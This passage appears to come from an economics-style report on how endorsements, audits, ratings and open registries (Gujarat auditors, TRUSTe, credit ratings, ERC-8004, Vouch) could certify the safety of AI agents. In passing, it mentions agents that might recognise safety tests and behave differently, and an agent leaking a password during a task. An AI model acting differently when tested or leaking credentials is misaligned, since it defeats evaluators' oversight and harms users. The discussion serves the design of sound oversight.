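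The results from Kolkata and South Africa are also more similar than they appear, because performance pay did not improve the average referral in Kolkata either. The benefit appeared only when Beaman and Magruder separated able referrers from the rest. Bryan and colleagues had no similar test of who was good at judging borrowers. Some of their referrers may have chosen well and others badly, but 245 loans would be too few to show the difference.

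Buyers of AI agents know much less about safety than the lender knew about credit, so a well-informed referrer could help them more. But few referrers are likely to be well informed. The men in Kolkata had just done the puzzles and knew what skills were needed, whereas a firm can use an unsafe agent many times without seeing it fail. Most firms that recommend an agent are probably like Kolkata's less able referrers, and a bonus would not help them choose a safe one. A bonus is more promising for firms that run their own safety tests or have detailed records of failures.

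### How Gujarat's auditors reported pollution

A buyer who cannot rely on what referrers happen to know can instead pay someone to measure safety. This brings back the problem of certifiers who please whoever pays them. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a remedy with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India.

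Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured pollutants in the plant's air and water, and reported to the plant and the regulator. An auditing team could take on at most 15 plants a year, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and an auditor caught filing false reports could lose its licence.

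Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the trial, cost about 40,000, so many auditors were apparently skipping some measurements. They had little reason to take them all, since a plant could choose an auditor known for lenient reports and the regulator barely looked at the results.

Duflo and colleagues checked the auditors' reports by sending engineers from independent colleges to measure the same pollutants at the same places. For airborne particles, auditors in the ordinary system reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit, and that 73% were between 75% and 100% of it. The engineers found 59% of the plants over the limit and only 19% in that range. Auditors seem to have made up figures that would satisfy the regulator without looking suspiciously good.

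### Changing who chooses and pays the auditor

The trial covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that were subject to the audit rule. The researchers picked about half at random for a new system, which ran for two years and changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
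- Engineers rechecked a random 20% of readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the rechecks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also rechecked some plants in the ordinary system, where auditors did not expect rechecks. The table uses the researchers' estimates to compare the two systems across all pollutants.

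| | Ordinary system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Readings within the limit, according to rechecks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 28.8% | 5.4% |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Some dishonesty remained, since auditors in the new system placed 39% of plants just below the limit for airborne particles, compared with 14% in the rechecks.

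These figures give a rough measure of how informative a passing report was. If auditors passed every reading that was truly within the limit, they also passed about 65% of those over it under the ordinary system and about 14% under the new one. A reading within the limit was therefore about 1.5 times as likely to pass as one over it under the ordinary system, and about 7 times as likely under the new one. In the AI market example, a ratio of 1.5 supports trade only if at least 45% of agents are safe, while a ratio of 7 supports it if at least 15% are.

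Some auditing firms worked under both systems in the same year, 9 in the first year and 15 in the second. The share of readings they reported as compliant was 18 percentage points lower at plants in the new system than at plants in the old one. More honest firms joining the new system cannot explain this difference, because the same firms changed their reports depending on who had hired them and who might check.

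Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on each other. If only the fee rose, auditors could keep the extra money and go on inventing figures. With rechecks alone, plants could still hire lenient auditors, and random assignment alone would not help if the fee was too low to pay for the measurements.

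Some separate evidence supports accuracy pay. When it began in the second year, the pollution levels that auditors reported under the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to those under the old system. The timing is consistent with an effect of accuracy pay, though something else could have changed at the same time.

### Whether honest audits reduced pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system. The reduction was mostly in water pollution, with no clear change in air pollution, and depended partly on a few very dirty plants in the ordinary system. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the difference shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero. They argue that the extreme readings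 were genuine, because those plants had a record of violations and other samples from them were also high.

The share of readings within the limit hardly rose. Nearly all the reduction in pollution came from the dirtiest plants, which the regulator was most likely to punish. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where its inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where pollution was less than one and a half times the limit. Most plants could therefore let an honest auditor report a small violation without much risk.

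The new system cost about $1,300 more per plant, including the plants' spending on pollution equipment. Duflo and colleagues put the benefits of cleaner air and water at about $7,300, though they call these estimates tentative. The trial lasted only two years, and over a longer period auditors might learn to collude with the engineers who rechecked their work.

### Applying the Gujarat rules to AI evaluators

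The rules on who chooses and pays the auditor would transfer directly to AI. The registry suggested earlier, which charges every applicant a fee and assigns the evaluator itself, could follow the Gujarat experiment by choosing evaluators at random and paying them the same amount whatever their verdict. The results from audit firms that worked under both systems also suggest that buyers should ask who paid for each verdict, since an evaluator that is reliable when paid by a registry may not be reliable when paid by a provider.

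The way evaluators are assigned would need some adjustment. An evaluator may need weeks to learn how a complicated agent works, so changing evaluators every year could waste a lot of effort. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for financial auditors for the same reason.

Rechecking for fairly frequent failures would be affordable. Repeating the 299 trials for one certificate in five would add about 3,600 to the average cost of a certificate, or 3.6 per contract if each certificate covers 1,000 contracts. The second evaluator could test without warning from an ordinary customer's account, making the test harder for the agent to recognise. Gujarat's plants knew when their auditors were coming and could run their pollution controls that day, but did not know when the engineers would arrive.

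Rechecks, like the reruns of public tests discussed earlier, would reveal little about rare failures. Two honest measurements of a plant's waste water should give similar numbers, so an invented number stands out. But if an agent fails in 1 contract in 10,000, an honest evaluator and one that ran no tests would both usually report 299 clean trials, and the recheck results would match both reports. Paying for accuracy would then reward both evaluators equally. A registry could instead check whether the evaluator did the work, for example by asking for complete recordings of a random sample of trials.

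A registry would also have less power than Gujarat's regulator. Plants had to accept the auditor assigned to them and could face closure if they filed no report, yet about 30% of the plants in the trial filed none in a given year. An AI provider that disliked its assigned evaluator could leave a voluntary registry and buy a certificate elsewhere. To keep providers from leaving, a registry would need legal backing or enough large buyers that refused to use unregistered agents.

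## Records of seals, ratings and referrals in older markets

Since the 1990s, websites have been able to choose a lenient certifier over a strict one. TRUSTe, the best-known certifier, sold a privacy seal that members could show on their registration and checkout pages. Bond issuers have paid for their own credit ratings since the 1970s, and some employers have kept years of records on referred workers. These long-running systems involved real money, but nobody assigned the endorsements at random.

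### A seal that attracted the wrong websites

In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman (2009) checked whether sites with a seal deserved more trust than sites without one. He used results from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited websites automatically. The software entered a different email address in each form it found and counted the messages each address received. It also installed the sites' programs on virtual computers and scanned for spyware. SiteAdvisor also checked for scams, excessive pop-ups and links to bad sites.

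Edelman matched these results to the membership lists of TRUSTe and a smaller rival, BBBOnLine, for about half a million of the most popular sites. The last column of the table gives the endorsement ratio, which here is the rate at which good sites held the seal divided by the rate at which bad sites did.

| Seal | Sites with the seal | Bad sites among them | Bad share with the seal | Bad share without it | Ratio |
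|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe | 924 | 50 | 5.4% | 2.5% | 0.45 |
| BBBOnLine | 287 | 3 | 1.0% | 2.5% | 2.4 |

A ratio below 1 means that a buyer should trust a site less after seeing the seal. TRUSTe asked little of its members. It relied mainly on their own descriptions of their practices, and some of its rules repeated what the law already required. It had revoked two certificates in ten years. It received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything. It also earned a fee only when it certified a site.

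Low standards alone would make a seal uninformative, but it becomes a bad sign when bad sites want it more than good ones do. In the AI market example, suppose a certifier passes every applicant and charges 50 per contract, and trusting buyers pay 100 for a certified agent. A safe provider, whose costs are 60, would lose 10 per contract by applying, while an unsafe one, whose costs are 20, would gain 30. Only unsafe providers would apply, so buyers would pay 100 for agents worth 10.

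Buyers should eventually learn to ignore such a seal, and then nobody would pay for it. Edelman suggests it can survive if some users never learn, or learn slowly from the quality of earlier members. TRUSTe began with reputable companies that hoped to avoid government regulation, and later members benefited from their good name. None of its 28 members in January 1998 were bad, compared with 1.8% of 1,467 in January 2000 and 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. (The last figure is below 5.4% probably because it includes members outside the list of popular sites.) Edelman had no old test results, so he applied recent ones to the old membership lists and may have misjudged sites that had since changed. Still, the trend is a reason not to judge a registry of AI agents by its first members.

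BBBOnLine examined applicants in more detail and required them to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. The evidence that this worked is weak. A random sample of 287 sites would contain three or fewer bad ones about 7% of the time. When Edelman looked only at sites with forms or downloads, his estimate for BBBOnLine turned negative, though it was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The programme also stayed small. It had issued only 631 certificates and had a backlog of applicants, and it later stopped accepting new ones.

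### TRUSTe's reply and the missing reviews

In reply to an early version of the study, TRUSTe (2006) said that 12% of applicants failed and that every successful applicant first had to change its site, policies or practices. It also objected that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy and sometimes marked good sites as bad. TRUSTe said that two of the four bad members Edelman had named had left the programme, and that a third had never been certified but was listed because of a database error. Removing all four from the figures would still leave 46 bad sites out of 920, or 5%.

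False alarms would explain the gap only if they were more common among TRUSTe's members. They may have been, because members tended to run complicated sites with more features for SiteAdvisor to test. Among sites with forms or downloads, the estimated effect of the seal was about half as large, but still negative and statistically significant.

TRUSTe's objection about privacy is stronger. Its rules did not cover spyware or the number of emails a site sent, so a member could fail SiteAdvisor's tests without breaking TRUSTe's rules. Edelman, who sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, argues that users took the seal as a general sign of good conduct. His figures are therefore better evidence that the seal misled users than that TRUSTe ignored its own rules. A buyer could likewise mistake an AI provider's data-security certificate for a general sign of good conduct.

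The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2015) alleged that between 2006 and 2013 TRUSTe skipped more than 1,000 of the annual reviews it had promised. The settlement, announced in 2014 and made final in 2015, required TRUSTe to give up $200,000 (FTC, 2014). That is less than $200 per missed review, while a member could pay up to $7,999 a year for the seal. A certifier that expects a penalty this small, up to eight years after skipping a review, has little financial reason to do the reviews.

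### When bond issuers began to pay

A bond is a loan that investors can trade, and a credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely the borrower is to repay it. John Moody sold the first ratings in a printed volume in 1909, when no law or investment rule required anyone to use them. *The Value of Ratings* (Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt, 2024) found that these ratings moved bond prices and reduced the gaps between what different investors knew. An endorsement that buyers paid for could therefore be useful without government support.

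The two main agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), switched from charging investors to charging issuers in the early 1970s. One possible reason is that cheap photocopying had made it easy for investors to share ratings without paying. Buyers could share verdicts on AI agents even more easily.

Moody's began charging bond issuers for ratings four years before S&P did. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Moody's ratings were higher while only Moody's charged issuers. After S&P began charging them in 1974, its ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average, and the difference disappeared. The increase saved an issuer about $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating,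 which suggests that S&P was pleasing its clients.

Bonsall (2014), in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, interprets the same change differently. He found that after agencies started charging issuers, they became more accurate and timely at predicting defaults, relative to agencies that charged investors. Firms that got more favourable ratings from these agencies also went on to earn higher profits. He attributes this to paying issuers giving agencies more private information, so some of the higher ratings may have corrected earlier ones that were too low.

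Both accounts could be partly right, since an agency can learn more about its clients and also rate the most valuable ones too generously. AI evaluators face the same trade-off because they often need a provider's cooperation to test an agent thoroughly. Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, accepts that issuers shop for high ratings but argues that banning issuer payment would not be enough to make ratings accurate. The trial in Gujarat also combined a new way of paying auditors with rechecks of their work.

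### What a third rating agency changed

Fitch, a much smaller rating agency than Moody's and S&P, increased its share of bond ratings in a typical industry from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007. It grew faster in some industries than in others. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, used these differences to study how the two larger agencies responded to the competition.

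Ratings from S&P and Moody's rose where Fitch gained market share. When Fitch's share was 14 percentage points higher, about one firm in five had a rating one step higher, such as A instead of A−. The estimate fell to one in nine when Becker and Milbourn compared each firm with itself over time and adjusted for its finances. For individual bonds, the estimate was one in 17.

The ratings also became less useful for predicting default. In industries where Fitch had a small share, firms that S&P rated below BBB− were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as firms it rated higher, compared with only 2.2 times as likely where Fitch had a large share. Ordinary accounting figures predicted default equally well in both groups of industries, so the difference was not simply due to some firms being harder to judge.

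Models of rating shopping do not fit this case well. Moody's and S&P rated nearly all US corporate bonds whether or not the issuer paid, so an issuer could not hide a bad rating by refusing to buy it. Becker and Milbourn think a more likely explanation is that competition reduced the future profits an agency could protect by being accurate, as in Strausz's model of certifiers. A careless rating can also go unpunished for a long time, because agencies first rate many bonds ten or twenty years before final repayment is due.

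Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, dispute the result. They found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings once they adjusted for unobserved differences between industries. This weakens the case that competition inflated ratings, particularly as the original estimates were modest, but it does not settle whether ratings became worse at predicting default.

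Competition seems to have helped in some other markets. Becker and Milbourn cite a study of insurance companies in which ratings became more informative after S&P entered a market that one agency had dominated. They also cite evidence that competition improves the work of stock analysts, who make short-term predictions and so find out sooner when they are wrong. AI safety is closer to the bond market, because failures are rare and errors therefore take longer to discover.

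### Bad incentives or bad models in 2008

The most expensive rating failures involved securities built from mortgages and other loans. A bank would pool the loans and sell claims on the pool in layers, called tranches. The lowest tranche took the first losses, so agencies could rate the top one AAA even if the loans were risky. Moody's downgraded 36,346 tranches in 2007 and 2008, and nearly a third of them had been rated AAA (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2010, *The Credit Rating Crisis*).

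Issuers of these securities could shop for ratings, because an agency could not rate a pool without private information about the loans. Benmelech and Dlugosz looked for signs of this in about 28,000 tranches. Tranches with only one rating were about 6 percentage points more likely to be downgraded than others of the same kind and year. In the unadjusted figures, agencies downgraded 13% of tranches with one rating but 22% of those with three, perhaps because the most complicated securities needed more ratings.

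Only about 6% of tranches had a single rating, so issuers shopping for one favorable rating cannot explain most of the downgrades. Benmelech and Dlugosz thought a more important cause was the agencies' models, which underestimated how many loans could fail together. Suppose a pool contains ten loans, each with a 10% chance of default, and the top tranche loses money only if at least four default. If the defaults are independent, the chance of a loss is about 1.3%. If the loans all default together, it is 10%. Many of the worst securities were close to the second case. On average, 70% of the assets behind them were mortgage or home-equity securities, and about 75% dated from 2005 and 2006, so a fall in house prices affected most of them at once.

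A second rating gave investors little protection against this mistake. S&P and Fitch gave the same initial rating to 81% of the tranches they both rated.

Honest mistakes do not explain everything. Griffin and Tang, in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, examined 916 collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), a type of security often built from tranches of other pools. On average, the AAA portion was 12.1% larger than the rating agency's own model implied, and the model's results were more accurate than the final ratings. An agency only following a bad model would have had no reason to depart from it in the issuer's favour.

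Other evidence points to incentives. Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Vickery found in *MBS ratings and the mortgage credit boom* that riskier mortgage pools received a smaller share of high ratings, so the ratings contained information. But rating standards fell between the start of 2005 and mid-2007, as the market peaked. He, Qian and Strahan (2011) found in *Are All Ratings Created Equal?* that securities from large issuers later lost more value than those from small issuers. Investors had already demanded higher returns on the large issuers' securities during the boom, so some seem to have suspected that agencies favoured their biggest clients, as Bolton and colleagues' model predicts.

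The ratings of ordinary mortgage securities were less wrong than the number of downgrades suggests. *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008* reports that those rated AAA had lost an average of 2.3% by 2013, and calls their misrating "modest". The NBER's 2018 summary of that work, *Evaluating the Role of Credit Ratings in the 2008 Crisis*, concludes that it casts doubt on the claim that rating failures helped trigger the crisis. These findings do not clear the agencies of blame for their ratings of CDOs, which concentrated the risk of the lower tranches.

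Bad models probably explain why the rating agencies failed together, while incentives help explain why they made exceptions for issuers and relaxed their standards in the boom. The two problems reinforced each other, because issuers could choose the agency with the most lenient model. A registry that assigned AI evaluators at random would prevent that choice, but it would not help if every evaluator on its list had overlooked the same fault.

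### Agencies that vouched for untested workers

Endorsement has a better record in online hiring. In *Landing the First Job*, Stanton and Thomas (2016) studied a market where employers hire people for remote work such as programming. Employers could hire anyone directly, but small outsourcing agencies that workers could join still appeared. New workers who belonged to an agency were much more likely to find a job than similar workers who did not, and they earned more at first. The advantage shrank once good independent workers had received good public ratings. Stanton and Thomas conclude that agency membership signaled to employers that an untested worker was likely to be good.

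The agencies were useful only briefly because employers could soon judge the workers themselves. If good workers succeed at 92% of jobs and poor ones at 55%, three successes in a row are better evidence than an endorsement that good workers are three times as likely as poor ones to get. If unsafe AI agents fail in 1 contract in 100, it takes about 110 clean contracts to match that endorsement as evidence that an agent is safe. An agency that could identify safe agents would therefore be useful for much longer, but buyers would also take much longer to find out whether it could.

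### What company records show about referred workers

Brown, Setren and Topa (2014), in *Do Informal Referrals Lead to Better Matches?*, used records from one large US company that showed which applicants employees had referred. Referred applicants were more likely to be hired, started on higher pay and stayed longer. Their pay advantage disappeared by the third year, and from the fifth year they earned less than other workers. This fits the idea that a referral gives an employer early information, which matters less as the employer sees the person work.

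But referred workers were no more likely to win promotion, which is surprising if they were better at their jobs. Brown and colleagues also describe a study by Burks and others of nine large firms, in which referred workers quit less often and did better on some measures of productivity. They did not score higher on cognitive ability or personality, so the referrals may have identified people who suited the job rather than people who were more able in general.

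Staying longer in a job can also be a poor sign of a worker's quality. In *The Heterogeneous Impact of Referrals on Labor Market Outcomes*, Lester, Rivers and Topa (2021) used a broad US survey that separated referrals by business contacts from those by family and friends. Workers referred by business contacts started on higher pay than workers without a referral but left sooner, because they kept receiving other offers. Those referred by family or friends started on lower pay and stayed longer, because they received few other offers. In the model Lester and colleagues fitted to these patterns, only business referrals worked mainly by selecting more productive workers.

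A firm that recommends an AI agent to another firm is more like a business contact than a relative. Even so, long use of an agent does not prove that the referral was good. A firm may keep an agent because it would be expensive to replace, or because it has not failed yet.

### Selection and late discovery

Brown and colleagues do not claim that referrals caused the differences they found. Applicants with useful contacts differ from other applicants in ways that company records do not capture. Stanton and Thomas face a similar problem, because agencies and workers choose each other.

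Selection matters less to a buyer who only wants to know what an endorsement predicts. In 2006, a user was right to be wary of sites with TRUSTe's seal, whether the seal made sites worse or attracted bad ones. Selection matters more to someone designing a registry, because new rules can change who applies. If every site had been required to apply to TRUSTe, the seal would probably have been nearly uninformative instead of a bad sign, because TRUSTe's examination was lenient.

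All these records also depend on somebody noticing failures. A bond default is public and has a date, and an employer knows when a worker leaves. SiteAdvisor could detect a site that sent junk mail by giving it one email address. Suppose that 5.4% of certified AI agents and 2.5% of uncertified ones were unsafe, and that unsafe agents failed in 1 contract in 100. In 100,000 contracts with each group, the certified agents would cause about 54 failures and the uncertified ones about 25. A complete register would show the difference clearly, but one that traced only one failure in ten would record about 5 and 2 or 3, a difference that could easily be chance. Running 299 trials on each of 924 certified agents, the number of TRUSTe members in Edelman's comparison, would cost about 16.6 million.

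## Records of open registries and community vouching for AI agents

TRUSTe and the credit rating agencies employed people to decide what deserved an endorsement. Some newer systems for AI agents have no such gatekeepers. Under ERC-8004, a standard for the Ethereum blockchain, anyone can register an agent and almost anyone can rate it. The registrations and ratings are public, so within months of the system's launch researchers could check how well it worked. Vouch, a tool for software projects, by contrast keeps people out until a trusted member lets them in.

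### What ERC-8004 was meant to show a buyer

De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) proposed the standard in *ERC-8004* so that agents from different organisations could find and hire each other without any earlier dealings. It has three registries:

- The Identity Registry gives each agent a number and an owner, and links to a file that describes the agent and how to reach it.
- The Reputation Registry stores ratings of agents by other accounts.
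- The Validation Registry is for checks of an agent's work by outside validators, who might repeat the job and forfeit a stake if they report falsely.

The designers wanted buyers to match the evidence to the risk. Ratings might be enough for an agent that orders pizza, but one that helps with medical diagnosis would need stronger checks. A later draft, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, warned that the standard could not guarantee that an agent's advertised abilities worked or were harmless, and that false identities could still inflate ratings. The designers expected other services to filter the ratings and turn them into useful scores.

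The early drafts let a client rate an agent only if the agent had authorised the client to do so when accepting the job. The version that went live in January 2026 dropped this rule, so any account can now rate an agent unless the account is registered as the agent's owner or operator. The old rule would have blocked ratings from rivals who had never hired the agent, but not from fake customers working with the agent's provider.

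### What the registries held in May 2026

In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and rating on the Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base blockchains up to 13 May 2026 and found 173,473 registered agents.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
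| Agents with at least one rating | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no rating once flagged reviewers are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of shifting a score | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Most registrations were placeholders. On Ethereum, 53% of agents had no link to a file at all. On BNB Smart Chain, most had a valid file, but few files listed a service that a buyer could use. Even the figures of 3% to 15% may be too high, because Xiong and colleagues counted the services that files declared, and some of those may not have worked. ASPERN, a website that tracks agent registries, reports that only 683 of the 2,579 hosts it contacted answered. (One host can serve many agents, so this is not a share of agents.)

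A placeholder entry in a registry is not necessarily fraudulent. One platform, Nookplot, registered 6,975 agents on Base and transferred nearly all of them to separate accounts. But a buyer learns almost nothing from an agent's registration, since an unsafe provider can register as easily as a safe one.

Agent Name Service, now run by the Linux Foundation, makes it harder to invent an identity for an agent. According to It's FOSS's *Agent Name Service is Now Part of The Linux Foundation*, an operator must prove that it controls an internet domain, and each version of its agent gets a separate name, so a buyer could tell when test results came from a different version. The service confirms who is behind an agent but doesn't assess how the agent behaves.

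### Why the ratings carry little information

By May, the Reputation Registry held about 155,300 ratings of 34,500 agents, but the reviewers did not use a common scale, so an average of their ratings is meaningless. A rating of 4 could mean four stars out of five or 4 points out of 100, and some reviewers on Base used the same field to record an agent's revenue in dollars.

Few ratings came with evidence that the reviewer had used the agent. On each of the three blockchains, at least 98.7% of ratings had neither a proof of payment nor a link to a task. Xiong and colleagues also found that, during the study, only 6.2% of reviewers on Base sent anyone the kind of payment that agents normally use. Some of the others may have paid in another way or used a free service, but it seems unlikely that most did.

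Shifting a score is also very cheap. Among Base agents whose income Xiong and colleagues could trace, the median agent had received $0.70, about 259 times the median cost of shifting a score. Mittal's model of credentials requires a false claim to cost more than it brings in, and these ratings fall far short of that requirement. Xiong and colleagues did not establish whether anyone lost money because of a manipulated score, and with so little money at stake, it isn't clear what the coordinated reviewers hoped to gain.

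Even if the ratings had been honest, buyers could not have learned much about safety from so few. Rated agents on Base had an average of 4.3 ratings each. If unsafe agents fail in 1 contract in 100, 4.3 ratings from real contracts that finished cleanly would raise the probability that an agent is safe from 50% to only 51%.

### How far to trust the flags

To find coordinated reviewers, Xiong and colleagues traced the first money sent to each reviewer's account back to its source. They flagged reviewers who shared a source, whether on one blockchain or several. They ignored sources that were programs instead of ordinary accounts, treating them as part of the blockchains' infrastructure.

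A shared funding source is good evidence that accounts are not independent, but it isn't proof. Customers of a cryptocurrency exchange may all receive their first money from one of the exchange's accounts, and Xiong and colleagues do not mention in their main text that they removed such accounts. If many reviewers came from the same few exchanges, the flagged shares are too high. This explanation is less likely for the largest groups, because their members moved across many agents, giving the same scores under the same labels. Xiong and colleagues think this pattern looks more like automation than independent opinion.

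Automated ratings are not always dishonest. If all the flagged reviewers had been promoting agents, removing their ratings should lower scores. Among Ethereum agents that still had other ratings, scores fell by a median of 11 points. But they rose by a median of 9 points on BNB Smart Chain and hardly changed on Base. Some flagged accounts may belong to services that rate every agent they can find. A buyer should still count a group of them as one opinion, as in the earlier example of an endorser who always copies another.

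The method can also miss coordination or automation. It looks for groups of accounts, so a single account that rates hundreds of agents may not be flagged. These misses matter because the study's figures imply that only about 6,000 of the 173,473 registered agents, or 3.5%, had a rating from an unflagged reviewer.

### How few accounts supply the ratings

*A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (Liu, 2026) covers the first 10,000 agents, which were all registered within eight hours on 29 January 2026. By early April, 197 accounts had given 980 ratings to 628 of these agents. One account gave 65.8% of the ratings, and the top three together gave 71.4%.

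The busiest account rated 576 different agents, almost entirely under the labels "liveness" and "trust", so Liu thinks automated monitors supplied most of the ratings. Knowing that an agent is running is useful, but an unsafe agent can answer a monitor as reliably as a safe one. Such a rating therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and should not change a buyer's belief about safety.

*From Agent Identity to Agent Economy* (Mafrur and Khusumanegara, 2026) used the same data and found that only 18 agents, fewer than 1 in 500 of those registered, had ratings from more than one account.

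Later data from Ethereum look similar, which suggests that the first day's registrations were not unusually poor. OB-David reported in a forum post, *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, that about 95% of agents still had no reviewer by 9 June, and that agents rarely rated each other. One reply suggested that agents might be building trust in dealings that are not recorded on the blockchain, but that would not help a buyer who has only the registry.

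A broader count on 3 August 2026, in *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026), found 386,665 registered agents and 527,270 ratings across 26 blockchains, with 79% of the ratings on Base. It used a different data source, which listed fewer agents on Base than Xiong and colleagues had found in May, so comparing the two studies doesn't measure growth. The August count does not separate coordinated ratings from independent ones. ASPERN's live tally is higher, at 941,317 registrations, but only 22% of those have a readable file.

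Jin and colleagues also counted 11.6 million payments on Base in 30 days through a system that lets software pay for services automatically. The average payment was 5.5 cents. At that price, 299 test purchases would cost about $16, so an endorser might do better to test services than to collect opinions about them. However, checking the results could cost far more than the purchases unless software could do it reliably.

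### Proposed repairs

Xiong and colleagues recommend six changes to the standard:

- Define one test of whether an agent is active, and hide agents that fail it.
- Give each kind of rating a fixed unit and range.
- Replace the simple average with a median or something similar, and limit how much any one reviewer can affect it.
- Require evidence of a payment or task with each rating, or at least mark the ratings that have it.
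- Make influence over a score more expensive as more money depends on it, for example by requiring a stake.
- Group reviewers by their source of money or verified identity, and cap each group's influence.

They have not built or tested these changes. Stakes and caps most directly address the low cost of false ratings, but a cap on each source of money could also exclude honest reviewers who use the same exchange.

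A median would protect a score from one false rating, but it would also hide a single serious failure. Suppose 99 buyers rate an agent 100, and one, whose contract ended in a large loss, rates it 0. The median is 100, the same as for an agent that never fails. A registry that used medians would need to show a separate count of confirmed failures.

Evidence of payment shows that money moved, but not that the buyer and provider were independent or that the work was safe. OB-David points out that demanding more proof could also discourage genuine reviewers. Zhang and colleagues cite the weakness of these ratings when they present AgentValve, which limits payments to accounts with few links to honest agents.

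*Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, 2026) describes Cairn, a rating platform where agents are asked to attach evidence to their ratings. Cairn gives older ratings less weight and treats scores based on only a few ratings with caution. Chard tested it in simulations with liars and colluding reviewers. Giving older ratings less weight makes sense for agents whose underlying models change, but reports of rare failures would also lose weight over time.

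Owners can also sell their agents' identities. Singh (2026) warns in *What is ERC-8004?* that an agent's reputation goes with its identity, so a buyer of the agent's services needs to check whether the owner has changed. Liu recorded transfers of 1,816 of the first 10,000 agents. Most took place within two days of the launch, before the agents could have earned much of a reputation, so they were probably not sales of good reputations.

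### The registry that has not launched

The Validation Registry, the part of ERC-8004 closest to a certificate, has no track record. Xiong and colleagues found no working version on the three live blockchains by May, and Singh wrote in September that its developers had withdrawn it for rework.

Some developers have tried the idea on test networks, where no real money is at risk. In the *ERC-8004* discussion thread, one team described a system that lets anyone challenge an agent's result within a set period, with the loser of the dispute forfeiting a stake. Another team described bonds that compensate the client if an agent fails. Both resemble the stakes discussed earlier, but these tests can't show whether such stakes are large enough to outweigh a bribe.

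In the published design, the agent's owner chooses the validator, so owners could favor lenient ones. But the blockchain records each request before the validator answers, so a buyer could notice a missing verdict. These entries form the record of examinations suggested earlier as a remedy for shopping around.

The design also has validators check individual pieces of work rather than the whole agent, so a buyer can infer very little about the next job from one successful check. Checking every result before using it could prevent some losses, but only when the fault is visible in the result. A validator who saw only a finished report would not know that the agent had leaked a password while writing it.

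### How Vouch admits contributors

Open-source software projects publish their code and usually let anyone propose changes. Before AI tools, a person had to understand the code to write a plausible change, and this effort kept most poor submissions away. In economic terms, the effort was a signal. AI now lets anyone write a plausible change with little effort, but project members still have to spend time reviewing submissions.

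*Vouch* (Willison, 7 February 2026) describes the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto's response to low-quality AI-generated submissions to open-source projects. A project that uses Vouch keeps a list of approved people, and its software can automatically close submissions from anyone else. Members can also "denounce" a person, which blocks them. According to It's FOSS's *Mitchell Hashimoto Launches 'Vouch' to Fight AI Slop in Open Source Ecosystem*, only people who already have permission to change the project's code can vouch for or denounce others. Newly approved contributors cannot approve anyone, so false accounts cannot let each other in. Members still review every change before accepting it.

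Each project that uses a list like this sets its own policy for approving people. On Hashimoto's own projects, newcomers who know nobody can get approved just by introducing themselves and describing what they would like to do. A project that approved only people its members already knew would exclude good contributors outside their network, as in the hiring models.

Easy admission also weakens the screening. Suppose ten people submit changes, only one change is useful, and each takes 30 minutes to review. Without Vouch, the project spends 300 minutes on them. With Vouch, if only the useful contributor and one other person bother to write an introduction, which takes 2 minutes to read, the project approves both and spends 64 minutes in total. But AI can write introductions too. If all ten people send convincing ones, the project spends 320 minutes, more than without Vouch.

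A fall in poor submissions would not show that Vouch works, since a project could get the same result by closing to everyone. Suppose there are now twenty submitters, two of them useful, and one of the useful ones gives up when asked for an introduction. If two of the others get in, the project spends 96 minutes instead of 600 but receives one useful change instead of two. Tired volunteers might welcome that, but a project short of contributors might not. The loss of useful changes would be hard to measure because nobody sees the ones people decide not to send.

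### What happens when projects share their lists

Projects can combine their Vouch lists, so that a newcomer approved by one project does not need separate approval from another. This also gives contributors a stronger reason to avoid misconduct, because someone denounced by one project could lose access to several.

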